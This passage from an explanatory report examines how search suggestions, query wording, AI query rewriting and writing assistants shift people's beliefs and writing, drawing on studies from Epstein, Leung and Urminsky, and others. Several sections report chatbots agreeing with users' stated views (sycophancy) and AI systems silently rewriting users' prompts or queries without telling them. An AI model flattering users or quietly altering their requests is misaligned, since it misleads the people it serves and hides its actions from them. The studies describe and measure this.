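|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 39.6% |
| Four positive | 35.6% | 48.9% |
| Three positive, one negative | 1.8% | −7.5% |
| Four negative | −43.4% | −40.5% |

A positive number means votes moved towards the candidate in the search box (or, for people who saw no suggestions, towards the candidate the results favoured). The two columns may come from separate runs. Epstein and colleagues submitted a summary with the 661-person figures to a conference on 19 September 2017, the same day they began collecting data from the 340 people, according to the longer paper. Neither document explains how the two sets of figures are related, but they show a similar pattern.

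The main weakness is that the shift in votes reflects the combined effect of the suggestions and the biased search results. The researchers programmed their imitation search engine to put pages favouring the candidate named in the search box first when someone clicked a positive suggestion, and to reverse that order when someone clicked a negative one.

The table points to the search results as the cause of the shift in votes. Among the 661 people, those who saw no suggestions shifted their votes about as much as those who saw four positive ones, and both groups got results with the same slant. The suggestions mattered only because they determined which results people received. This also explains why the mixed list hardly moved votes overall. In the 340-person version, 45% of the people who saw that list clicked the negative suggestion and read results that favoured the opponent, while the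 others read results that favoured the candidate, so the two shifts roughly cancelled out.

Epstein's defence is that the connection exists in real life too, because biased results "are automatically produced when people click biased search suggestions". He has a point. A search for "Tim Kaine scandal" will surely bring up less flattering pages than a search for "Tim Kaine office", but he would have to measure how much less flattering they are. Real results for a scandal may include denials, fact-checks or an article explaining that there was no scandal. To isolate the suggestion's effect, he would have needed a group that clicked on it and then got ordinary results. Experiments that vary only the wording of a query come closer to this.

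His participants were also unusually easy to sway. He excluded anyone who knew much about Australian politics, and the 340 who remained rated their familiarity with the two candidates at 1.4 and 1.2 out of 10. He acknowledges that undecided voters who know little about the candidates tend to shift more than those who know a lot. Americans who were undecided about Hillary Clinton in 2016, unlike his participants, had been hearing about the candidate for decades.

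The experiment doesn't show what people would have asked without suggestions, because no participant could type a question. The researchers chose which candidate each participant looked up, and those who saw suggestions had to click one of the four to get any results.

### The 90/10 claim

The largest shift in the table, 48.9%, would turn an even split among undecided voters into about 74 to 26. Epstein says that suggestions could turn an even split into more than 90 to 10, but no group in either version of the experiment moved nearly that far.

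Epstein gets the larger figure by adding two shifts. In the 2018 paper, he and his colleagues add the 35.6% for four positive suggestions to the 43.4% for four negative ones, which gives a winning margin of 79 points. This assumes that a voter who looked up both candidates would shift by the full amount twice, which they never tested. In the longer paper, he adds 48.9% to 39.6%, but the 39.6% comes from the people who saw no suggestions.

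Four negative suggestions are also a poor match for the manipulation he has in mind, in which a search engine hides negative suggestions for the candidate it favours and lets one or more appear for the opponent. The mixed list is closer. Suppose voters start evenly split, and half look up the favoured candidate and see four positive suggestions, while the rest look up the opponent and see the mixed list. Using the shifts in the table, the favoured candidate would win by about 58 to 42 with the 2018 figures and 64 to 36 with the later ones. Those would still be very large effects in a close election, but they depend on the same deliberately biased results and unfamiliar candidates.

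Epstein and colleagues also claim that the shift happens "without people's awareness". Epstein never asked participants whether they had noticed anything about the suggestions, only whether they had noticed bias in the results, and 37% of those who saw suggestions apparently had. He replies that a search engine could disguise the bias by mixing in a few results for the other side, as he had done in earlier experiments, and that real suggestions appear too briefly for most people to detect a slant. But if people barely glance at real suggestions, an experiment that makes them study a fixed list and choose from it will probably overstate how much the list affects them.

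### Google's denial and later experiments

The dispute over Clinton began with a video that the American outlet SourceFed posted in June 2016. Epstein later took his own screenshots, which show that on 3 August 2016 typing "hillary clinton is" brought up eight suggestions on Bing, seven of them negative, and two on Google, "hillary clinton is winning" and "hillary clinton is awesome". From his experiments, he estimates that suggestions and results together could have moved between 1.48 million and 2 million votes to Clinton if Google had suppressed negative suggestions for her for months and let them appear for Trump.

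Google denied favouring Clinton, and its filter for disparaging terms next to a person's name, which it described publicly in 2016, could account for the difference from Bing. The filter would remove "hillary clinton is a liar" however many people searched for it. Epstein replies that the filter had exceptions, and cites "trumpisanidiot", which Google suggested in July 2020. That example shows that the filter missed some terms, but it dates from four years after the election, and a handful of screenshots can't establish whether the misses favoured one side. Finding out would take repeated searches for many politicians. Even proof of a slant would not show that it changed any votes, because the estimate of up to 2 million votes is still based on the experiment with the Australian candidates.

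None of the five experiments tested what Google did, and Epstein says in the paper about them that he does not want to enter the debate about how favouritism might arise in suggestions. In the accompanying testimony, however, he told senators that Google had used "subliminal techniques" to shift more than 2.6 million votes to Clinton.

His later work deals with biased content more generally. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) repeated the ranking experiment with other topics, in what they call a close replication, and again found that opinions moved in the direction of the bias. The effect is therefore not confined to elections, but a replication by the researcher who first reported an effect is a weaker check than one by people with no stake in it. The study also varied the order of results, not search suggestions, so it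 adds no evidence about the effect of suggestions.

Epstein expects repetition to strengthen the influence, because a voter may see similar suggestions hundreds of times before an election. Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025), in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, report that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can produce increasingly large shifts in opinion. Poudel and colleagues found no such build-up in people's queries over six rounds, but their experiment lasted only a few minutes and measured searches rather than beliefs, which may respond differently.

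## Does the wording of a question change what people conclude?

A suggestion may change what the woman with the prescription reads without changing her opinion of the drug. Epstein's voting experiment couldn't show whether suggestions alone change opinions, because he rearranged the search results to match the suggestions. In a better test, researchers give people different queries, let an ordinary search engine answer them, and then ask people what they believe.

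### Searching from opposite sides

Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, tested this as part of a series of 21 studies with 9,906 participants. They randomly assigned 1,658 people an exact query to type into Google about one of six topics. On nuclear energy, for example, some searched for "nuclear energy is good" and others for "nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, after seeing the results, people leaned towards the side their query favoured, with effect sizes (d) from 0.29 for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy.

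Participants may also have guessed from the queries what the researchers wanted to hear. To check, Leung and Urminsky gave 251 other people different queries about caffeine but secretly showed them all the same results. Opinions did not differ by query, so the difference in the main experiment probably came from the search results people read.

In the caffeine experiment, the wording of a search query affected what people concluded. People with the query "caffeine health benefits" rated caffeine's effect on health at 5.06 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.51 for "caffeine health risks" and about 4.43 for a query that covered both. Google looks for pages that match the words in a query, so the "benefits" and "risks" groups both got relevant answers, but the first read mostly about the good that caffeine does and the second mostly about problems such as poor sleep and a racing heart.

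A difference in belief can also affect what people do. In a laboratory, Leung and Urminsky had 346 students in the Netherlands search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then pick an energy drink to take home. Of those who searched for benefits, 52% chose the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who searched for risks.

In another experiment, 674 people named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about and typed their own query. The search engine ignored it and searched for either the "health benefits" or the "health risks" of that item. Beliefs again followed the results, with a gap of 0.68 points. Leung and Urminsky report this as d = 1.97, which would be an enormous effect, but it doesn't fit their own test statistic, t, which is the gap divided by its standard error. For two groups of similar size:

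d ≈ 2t / √(degrees of freedom) = 2 × 4.51 / √672 = 0.35

Chatbot answers had a similar influence. Leung and Urminsky showed 774 people an answer that GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, had given to one of the slanted queries. The answers included the other side, and the one about caffeine's benefits, for example, warned of insomnia, but readers still leaned toward the query's slant. The caffeine effect also appeared with a version of Microsoft's Bing that used GPT-4 to answer searches.

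### The queries people write for themselves

Outside experiments, people choose their own queries, so Leung and Urminsky asked 768 people for their opinions on the same six topics and for the query they would use to learn more. An assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated which side each query favoured. Any query not rated exactly in the middle counted as slanted.

| Topic | Slanted queries | Correlation between belief and query | d after assigned Google search | d after ChatGPT answer |
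|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine and health | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 | unclear |
| Future petrol prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Future crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Coronavirus and the economy | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 | not tested |
| Bitcoin and society | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 | not tested |

(For ChatGPT and caffeine, Leung and Urminsky print d = 0.1 and call it highly significant. With about 97 people in each group, an effect that small would not be.)

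People's queries tended to match their beliefs only loosely. The highest correlation in the table was 0.24, which means that beliefs accounted for about 6% of the variation in queries (0.24 squared). When people chose a food or drink they were curious about, the correlation rose to 0.34, or about 12% of the variation. Only 8% of them said they had worded the query to confirm what they already thought, and leaving them out hardly changed the result.

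Leung and Urminsky describe a "narrow search effect", in which people's beliefs slant their queries, the queries bring up one-sided results, and the results leave the beliefs largely unchanged. To test the whole sequence, they had 751 people rate caffeine, write a query, search and rate caffeine again. Half searched with their own query and half with "caffeine health benefits and risks". If two people began one point apart, the shared query left them about 0.14 points closer together than their own queries did. The researchers estimated that the slant of people's own queries explained only about 7% of the link between their earlier and later beliefs.

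Wording therefore has a large effect when researchers tell people to search from opposite sides and a small one when people choose their own words, probably because most choose fairly neutral ones. A search suggestion could have an effect somewhere in between. If it adds "side effects" to a woman's otherwise neutral query, it slants her search much as the researchers' instructions slanted their participants' searches.

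### Searching to check a false story

People also search to check something they have just read, and may borrow their wording from it. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles, with or without encouragement to search online first. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles. Encouragement to search raised the share of false or misleading articles that people rated as true. The increase was 5.7 percentage points in the first experiment and between 6.6 and 10.7 points in the other four. In the second experiment, it was 7.1 points soon after the articles were published. It was still 6.6 points when new participants judged the same articles three to six months after publication, although fact-checkers had by then had time to respond.

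In the second experiment, people judged the same article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly called it false, 17.6% changed their answer to true. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to false.

In the fifth experiment, participants who searched installed a browser extension that recorded their queries and Google's top ten results. About 9% of the queries were just the article's headline or web address. Among searches about false articles, 77% of the queries that used the headline or address returned at least one unreliable news site, compared with 21% of other queries. Part of that gap arises because a pasted headline usually finds the article it came from. With the original article excluded from the results, the figures were 57% and 18%.

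Adding one word to a search query could affect whether it brought up unreliable sites. One headline claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the queries that contained that phrase, 63% brought up an unreliable site, while none of those with "famine" but not "engineered" did. Reliable outlets are unlikely to use the phrase, so searching for it leads people to sites that repeat the story.

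On these figures, pasted headlines account for only about a quarter of the searches that turned up an unreliable site, because so few people used them. Aslett and colleagues also randomised whether people searched, not how they worded their queries. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to paste the headline, and they may also have been easier to convince. Searching raised belief in false articles among people who got unreliable results, but not among those who got very reliable ones. It also raised belief in true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment.

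Searching sometimes makes misinformation less convincing. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* (2023), 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos before and after an internet search, and their average rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Their ratings were already low before they searched, so they may have been looking for reasons to reject the videos.

### One-sided questions in conversation

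People write longer and more expressive questions to a chatbot than to a search engine, which leaves more room for opinion. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, had 115 Americans research a controversial topic, such as universal health care or student debt, with either a web search page or a chatbot that ran on a 2023 version of GPT-4. Both tools drew on the same balanced collection of 47 documents for each topic. The researchers measured one-sided questioning like this:

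one-sidedness = (queries for the person's own view − queries against it) / all queries × 100

On average, the share of questions favoring the user's own side exceeded the share against it by 1.5 percentage points with web search, 15.0 with the chatbot, and 16.2 with a version of the chatbot that linked to its sources. People asked about three and a half questions each, so the gap for chatbot users averaged about half a question per person.

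Despite this, the groups did not differ in how their attitudes changed or in how one-sided their essays were. Balanced answers may have offset the slanted questions. The one sign of an effect on opinion came when participants then read two new articles. On a five-point scale of agreement, chatbot users favoured the article that matched their view by 1.8 to 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 points for web search users.

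In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues had the chatbot either agree or disagree with the user. One-sidedness was 15.6% with the neutral chatbot, rose to 42.9% with the agreeing one and fell only to 12.3% with the disagreeing one. Users of the agreeing chatbot moved 0.27 points further in the direction they already leaned, on a six-point scale, while the neutral chatbot's users did not move on average (p = 0.053). Users did not rate the agreeing chatbot as significantly more biased than the neutral one. The comparison isn't fully randomised, because the researchers took the neutral chatbot's users from the first experiment.

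### How chatbots respond to wording

More recent studies have compared the answers chatbots give to differently worded questions. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) put pairs of medical questions to eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *This Treatment Works, Right?*. One question in each pair was positive ("Does X work for Y?") and the other negative ("Does X not work for Y?"). Both questions came with the same summaries of clinical trials, and another model judged which conclusion each answer supported.

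The two answers supported the same conclusion in 72.0% of pairs, compared with 76.2% when the researchers asked the identical positive question twice. The wording therefore added about four percentage points of disagreement, far less than random variation between answers did. The wording mattered more in four-turn conversations where the user grew steadily more positive or negative about the treatment, and agreement fell from 78.4% to 70.7%. The experiment probably understates the effect of wording in ordinary use, because a chatbot that searches for its own documents may also find different ones when the question changes.

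The loss can be much larger when a model does the searching. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which models received a wrong hypothesis before they searched a collection with balanced evidence for and against it. Accuracy fell by up to 43.5 percentage points, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no detectable effect. Some models failed to retrieve enough of the opposing evidence, while others opened it and still reached the wrong answer. The search tool matched words, so a model that repeated the user's hypothesis in its query got documents that supported it, much as people who searched for "engineered famine" did.

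Whether the user asks or asserts also matters. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute wrote 40 debatable questions, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta, and turned each into matching statements. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Scores were close to zero for questions, about 24 percentage points higher for statements, and higher still when the user sounded more certain. The gap between questions and statements is partly due to how sycophancy is measured, because a user who only asks a question has given the model no opinion to agree with. Two of the tested models also did the scoring.

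Sounding less certain doesn't reliably make a model less likely to agree with the user. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) covers 106 models. Many resisted when a user ended a request for approval with "right?", but agreed when the user stated the same preference plainly, and agreed more when the user sounded unsure. This seems to contradict Dubois and colleagues, but they varied the certainty of statements, while this comparison included tags such as "maybe?" and "right?". Users can't easily tell which wording will get a frank answer.

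None of these four experiments measured what people concluded from the answers. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) calls the extent to which users reinforce their own biases through chatbots "largely unexplored".

### Who narrows the question?

It seems unfair to blame a search engine for answering a slanted question if the slant came from the user. Leung and Urminsky report that in the weeks after the 2020 American election, Google users in more Republican states searched more for "Trump won" or "Trump win" relative to the same phrases about Biden (r = 0.53). Google's suggestions may have contributed, but these users surely had their own hopes about the result.

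However, the same researchers showed that a system can give a broad answer even when the user asks a narrow question. They asked 793 people to question a chatbot about how age affects mental abilities. The chatbot gave a randomly chosen half the most relevant answer to their question, and gave the rest a balanced answer with several perspectives and the same word limit. People who read the balanced answers took a more positive view of ageing minds (3.98 versus 3.40). Both groups wrote their own questions and were assigned at random, so the difference came from the chatbot's instructions.

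The effect was similar with search results. In an experiment on the same topic with 770 people, those who saw a balanced set of results averaged 3.88, compared with 3.28 for those who saw results for their own queries. In a caffeine experiment with 193 people, Leung and Urminsky alternated results for the user's query with results for "caffeine health risks and benefits", and the average rating rose from 4.22 to 4.72. Users did not find the broader material less useful or less relevant in any of these experiments.

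Leaving users to broaden their searches themselves worked less well. Asking people to run a second search did not weaken the link between their first and final beliefs, though only 130 people took part. In a larger experiment, 431 people searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. When Leung and Urminsky asked them beforehand how the opposite query might have changed their beliefs, the gap between the groups shrank from 1.67 points to 0.87. Some ChatGPT users have taught themselves a similar habit. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes one who now asks open questions "without any hint of preferred response".

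In Sharma and colleagues' second experiment, people asked many more one-sided questions when the chatbot agreed with them, so part of the slant in their later questions probably came from the chatbot's earlier answers.

Leung and Urminsky's experiments showed that broadening changed people's average beliefs, but did not check whether those beliefs became more accurate. The experiments also used topics on which many people will change their minds, such as caffeine and ageing, and the researchers expect smaller changes where views are strong. They warn that where false claims are common, broader results could expose some users to more of them and others to fewer. In Biz New Orleans' *Tulane Study Reveals Online Searches Reinforce Bias*, Leung says her team still needs to find out when broadening would lead people to inaccurate content, and that it is moving on to more politically charged topics.

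## What happens when an assistant rewrites the question?

When a chatbot rewrites a question before searching the web, it bases its answer on the results of the new queries. The wording of those queries can affect what people conclude, as it did when Leung and Urminsky chose the queries, but the user may never see it.

### From one question to several searches

The assistant uses the conversation to estimate what the user wants and writes one or more search queries. It can search again after seeing the first results, and it then composes an answer from the pages it retrieved. OpenAI gives the example of a researcher who asks ChatGPT for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then for "CHS-114 conference 2025". The researcher mentioned neither CHS-114 nor a conference, and the second query depends on the results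 of the first.

ChatGPT may also add information from outside the conversation to the query, such as saved memories and the user's city, which it estimates from their IP address. According to OpenAI's guide for business and university customers, ChatGPT may also decide for itself whether to search.

Google (2025) says that query fan-out, in which the model writes its own search queries, happens "behind the scenes" in AI Mode, its conversational search. Seer Interactive's *Initial Research* looked at the fan-out queries that Google's Gemini 3 model writes. They averaged 6.7 words, 21.3% contained a year and 26.4% contained a brand name. About 95% had no measurable monthly search volume, so most are not queries that people type. Seer is a marketing agency with an interest in the subject. The brand figure also doesn't show that Gemini added the brands, because some users may have named them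 first.

Users can see an assistant's sources more easily than its search queries. On its help page, OpenAI explains how to open the pages an answer cites and advises users to check that those pages support the answer, but it doesn't explain how to view the queries. A user can therefore confirm that a source supports a claim and still not know whether the assistant searched for what they asked.

### The old boiler

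Suppose a man types "is it worth repairing my old boiler", and the assistant writes four queries. The example is invented.

| Query | What the assistant has assumed |
|---|---|
| new gas boiler replacement cost 2026 | The boiler runs on gas, and he would replace it with another gas boiler this year |
| average boiler lifespan | "Old" means close to the end of its life |
| new boiler energy savings | "Worth it" is about money, and he pays the bills |
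| best boilers 2026 | He is ready to buy |

Some of these assumptions are sensible. Adding the year, for instance, helps avoid outdated prices. But none of the queries covers the cost of a repair, and he may need only a cheap valve. The answer could therefore favour a new boiler even if every figure in it is correct.

Rewriting can take four forms. The assistant might correct or expand his question, by fixing a misspelling of "boiler" or adding "gas". It might split the question into separate searches on repair prices, replacement prices and running costs. It might ask him to clarify what is wrong with the boiler. Or it might replace his question with a different one without telling him, such as how much a new boiler costs. The four queries in the table replace his question, even though they look like a split, because none of them covers repair.

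A better split would have included the repair and perhaps something he hadn't considered, such as whether the boiler is still safe. It might work like the balanced answers Leung and Urminsky tested, which covered more than people had asked about. But their experiments didn't test the way AI search splits questions.

### An experiment with silent rewriting

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports the best experiment on silent replacement. The study recruited 2,059 people in December 2023 and analysed data from the 1,893 who completed the task properly. Each person saw a target image and had 25 minutes to reproduce it by writing at least ten prompts for an image generator. Participants earned $4, plus an $8 bonus if their best image ranked in the top 20%. The researchers knew exactly what each person was trying to get,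 which is often hard to know in studies of rewriting.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three systems: DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with its usual rewriting, in which GPT-4 revised each prompt before the image generator received it. None of the participants knew that a program might change their words. The researchers then scored each image's similarity to its target, much as Poudel and colleagues compared queries with headlines.

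People with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on this similarity scale than people with DALL-E 2, an effect size of about 0.19. With GPT-4 rewriting the prompts, the gain was only 0.0069:

share of the gain lost = 1 − 0.0069 / 0.0164 = 58%

Jahani and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 76% for this loss, which looks too narrow because the remaining gain of 0.0069 only just differed from zero (p = 0.042). A rough calculation from their other figures gives a range of about 20% to 95%. Rewriting very probably did harm in this task, but how much is uncertain.

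Jahani and colleagues read the revised prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning. The rewriting may also have made it harder for people to learn to write better prompts, because someone who changes one word and gets a picture based on a different prompt can't tell what the change did. People using DALL-E 3 without the usual rewriting wrote prompts 24% longer than DALL-E 2 users did, and their better prompts accounted for about half of the newer model's advantage. But the researchers reran only those two groups' prompts, so they couldn't separate the effect on learning from the damage that GPT-4 did to individual prompts.

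The 58% figure doesn't carry over directly to questions. The rewriting was meant to produce better-looking images, whereas these people wanted an exact copy. Someone who asks for "a nice lighthouse" may be glad of the extra detail. The experiment also probably understates the loss in its own task, because GPT-4 still altered some prompts in the group that was supposed to have none rewritten. (A writing assistant that revises a draft differs in that the writer normally sees the new version before using it.)

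### Does the rewritten question mean the same thing?

Researchers test whether AI search finds good documents and answers accurately far more often than they test whether it searched for what the user meant. They test what the user believes afterwards even less often. *Answer Bubbles* (2026), for example, compares five search systems on 11,000 real queries and finds that the same query leads to different sources and differently worded summaries, but it does not measure how users respond. *MillStone* (2025) examines how the arguments in a set of documents affect a model's stance, but deliberately leaves out the step where a system writes queries and finds the documents.

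Other tests vary the user's question and check the answer. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025), models answered health questions correctly most often when the question leaned towards the truth, less often when it was neutral, and least often when it leaned towards a falsehood. A rewrite that removed the slant might therefore help a misinformed user but hurt a well-informed one. *The Chameleon Nature of LLMs* (2025) measures how far models that search the web change their stance over a conversation. Neither result shows whether the search queries were faithful to the user's question.

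Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) measured faithfulness more directly in *WeFair*. They work at Tencent, whose WeChat app rewrites searches for short videos. They separated two kinds of error. In "intent drift", the rewriter adds or changes something that fits the user's history but not what the user wants now. For example, a search for "crepe cake" drifted towards recipes when the person wanted to watch people eating it. In "hallucination", the rewriter adds something that neither the query nor the history supports. If the man with the boiler had watched videos about heat pumps last month, adding "heat pump" to his query could be drift, while adding "gas" without any evidence would be hallucination.

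Ren and colleagues inferred what users had wanted from their next queries. If someone searched, clicked nothing, changed the query and then watched a video for more than ten seconds, the researchers took the second query as a clue to what the first one meant. They left out queries that came from clicking a suggestion. A language model then judged whether each rewrite matched what the user had wanted, and it agreed with human reviewers on 96.6% of a sample of 500.

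| Rewriter | Intent drift | Hallucination | Correctly left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.2% | 0.8% | 54% |
| WeFair | 5.4% | 2.4% | 53% |
| WeWrite | 16.5% | 6.4% | 10% |
| AWHCP | 14.9% | 7.3% | 4% |

(The last three rows are for models of about the same size. The error rates cover queries that needed rewriting, and the last column covers queries that didn't.)

Drift affected at most about one in six of the queries that needed rewriting. Unnecessary rewriting is more worrying, since even the two best systems in the table rewrote nearly half of the queries they should have left alone (last column). WeChat limits the effect of bad rewrites by also searching with the original query and using both versions to rank the videos.

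Ren and colleagues also tested WeFair on live searches for ten days. WeFair increased clicks by 2.95% compared with WeWrite, the rewriter already in use, and reduced the rate at which users reworded their own queries by 2.35%. That suggests the new rewriter came closer to what people wanted, although some may have settled for what it showed them. Because the test compared two rewriters, it doesn't show that rewriting is better than leaving queries alone.

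One of their successful examples shows how uncertain these judgments are. Someone who had watched employers' hiring notices searched for "Hangzhou Foreign Languages School", and WeFair added "recruitment". The results changed from exam scores and enrolment advice to teaching vacancies. The researchers count this as an improvement because the new results matched the need they had inferred. But if the searcher was a parent choosing a school, the rewrite made the results worse.

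A rewrite can also help by keeping the user's topic but dropping their opinion. Dubois and colleagues had models turn users' statements into questions before answering them. This reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and it worked best when a separate model did the rewriting. Dropping the opinion may help the man who says his boiler is finished, but it would annoy someone who wanted help making a case.

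*Conversational User-AI Intervention* (Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found benefits from more ordinary rewriting. The researchers took prompts from real ChatGPT conversations where users had seemed dissatisfied with the answer, and had a model improve them. When GPT-4o both rewrote the prompt and answered it, a GPT-4o judge preferred the new answer about 80% of the time. Some of that gain probably came from GPT-4o being a better chatbot than the one users had originally talked to. The judge preferred the new answer 43% of the time when a small model, Ministral-3B, did both jobs, and 67% of the time when Ministral-3B rewrote the prompt and GPT-4o answered it.

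The researchers themselves checked 100 rewrites and judged that 74% strongly preserved the user's intent, 21% preserved it somewhat and 5% did worse. Rewrites that only improved the structure or cut words mostly kept the meaning. Many of the failures occurred when the model turned requests for explicit or inappropriate writing into something more acceptable. The original users took no part, so nobody could ask them what they had meant.

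In 74 of the 100 conversations, the rewriter made assumptions about what the user wanted. The researchers rated these assumptions very plausible in 65% of those cases, but plausible assumptions did not clearly lead to better answers. The researchers suggest that early in a conversation, when a model has little context, it should ask the user instead of guessing.

### Asking the user

Models have tended to answer ambiguous questions without asking what the user meant. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised a majority of the ambiguous ones, though many also called clear questions ambiguous. When given only the question, they nearly always answered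 it. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of ambiguous questions, and less often when they also had retrieved pages to read. All ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer assistants ask more often.

Asking for clarification every time also has drawbacks. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) reports tests of this strategy with simulated users. On one set of ambiguous questions, it cut the average number of wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28, but it more than doubled the length of the conversation, and accuracy fell from 63.5% to 59.8%. Many of the extra questions were repetitive or irrelevant, and a real user might have given up.

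Good clarifying questions can also make people less careful with the answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Each task had fixed requirements. The assistant asked a random half of the participants two questions about their preferences before it answered. Everyone received three answers, two of which broke one of the requirements.

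| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted correct answers unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted flawed answers unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Participants who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt that the assistant understood them better. Part of the rise in acceptance was reasonable, because the answers they received fitted the preferences they had just given, while the other group received answers based on preferences that the researchers had picked at random. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they pointed out the errors (30% with questions and 38% without).

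However, people were more likely to accept a wrong answer when the error concerned a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. In the smart lock task, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether the user wanted to fit it herself, and then recommend a lock for self-installation that took two weeks to arrive. People accepted answers with this kind of error 60% of the time, compared with 43% when the error concerned something the assistant hadn't asked about. They also pointed out the error less often, in 23% of cases compared with 37%. They had just told the assistant what they wanted on that point, so they may have seen their preference in the answer and assumed that the rest was right.

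## Do writing assistants change what people write?

People who use a writing assistant can usually reject anything they don't mean, unlike the people whose image prompts GPT-4 silently rewrote. Checking every suggestion carefully would keep the assistant from changing the content of their texts, but in experiments writers accepted a good deal that they would not have written themselves, including kinds of changes they say they don't want.

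### What people write about

Poddar, Sinha and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to introduce themselves to others while an assistant suggested how their sentences might continue. For the study, *AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation*, the researchers tuned the assistant's language model to favor one of three topics: work, personal interests or hospitality. The results suggest that this affected which topics people wrote about. It could do so without leading anyone to write something false, since most people can say something true about both their job and their hobbies. Likewise, the woman with the prescription could honestly write to her doctor about either muscle pain or her risk of a heart attack, and the doctor would answer whichever letter she sent.

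Suggestions may also give people ideas that they then put into their own words. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that for every suggestion people saw on a topic, they typed about two more words on it, not counting any text they accepted from the assistant. Participants also described picking up ideas from suggestions and developing them. But an assistant bases its suggestions on the text so far, so someone who has started writing about addiction will probably see more suggestions about addiction. The two extra words may therefore partly reflect what people had already chosen to write about.

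Longer suggestions seem to give people more ideas. In earlier research, Arnold and colleagues found that single-word predictive text suggestions helped people write faster but didn't inspire them, while longer phrases gave them ideas but could distract them. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) describe this trade-off in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. Their experiment used suggestions of up to ten words.

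### Indian and American writers

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States and randomly assigned them to write with or without suggestions from GPT-4o. Each participant wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave.

An assistant's suggestions can make up about half of a text even when people accept few of them. Participants accepted only 12.3% of the suggestions they saw, but text from the assistant made up 53% of the average Indian participant's essay and 42% of the average American's. Most of the other suggestions disappeared as people kept typing.

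The assistant always suggested pizza or sushi first as a favourite food, and Christmas first as a festival. Indian participants mostly kept to their own choices.

| Indian participants who wrote about | Without suggestions (24 people) | With suggestions (36 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0 | 3 |
| Christmas | 3 (12.5%) | 5 (13.9%) |
| An Indian public figure | 13 (54%) | 16 (44%) |

These numbers are too small to show a change in topic. If three of the 60 people would have chosen sushi anyway, there was about a one in five chance that random assignment would put all three in the group with suggestions.

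The evidence on style is stronger. Agarwal and colleagues measured how similar the essays were, using the same kind of score that Poudel and colleagues used for queries and headlines. The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them (d = 0.44). To find out which group's writing had shifted more, the researchers compared essays written with suggestions in one country with essays written without them in the other. Suggestions brought Indian essays closer to unaided American ones (d = 0.22) and, to a lesser extent, American essays closer to unaided Indian ones (d = 0.12).

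This is weak evidence that Indians moved towards Western styles. Both effects are small, and the difference between them is even smaller. The significance tests also treat every pair of essays as independent evidence, although the 6,960 pairs in the main comparison came from only 118 people.

The most striking result came from the emails, where a program that guessed each writer's country was right for 82.9% of those written without suggestions and 60% of those written with them. The emails didn't mention festivals or dishes that could identify the writer's country, and suggestions reduced grammatical errors by similar amounts in both countries, so corrected English doesn't explain the drop. But the assistant's most common phrases for this task included "finds you well", which would make anyone's emails sound more alike. The result shows that the two groups' emails became harder to tell apart,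 but it doesn't show that the Indian emails came to sound American.

Some of the essays show the kind of detail that may be lost when people write with suggestions. One Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with her family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who had suggestions, also mentioned lamps and fireworks but then wrote of "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", which would suit almost any festival. The researchers picked these examples, so they illustrate the change but not how common it was.

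### Edits that change the meaning

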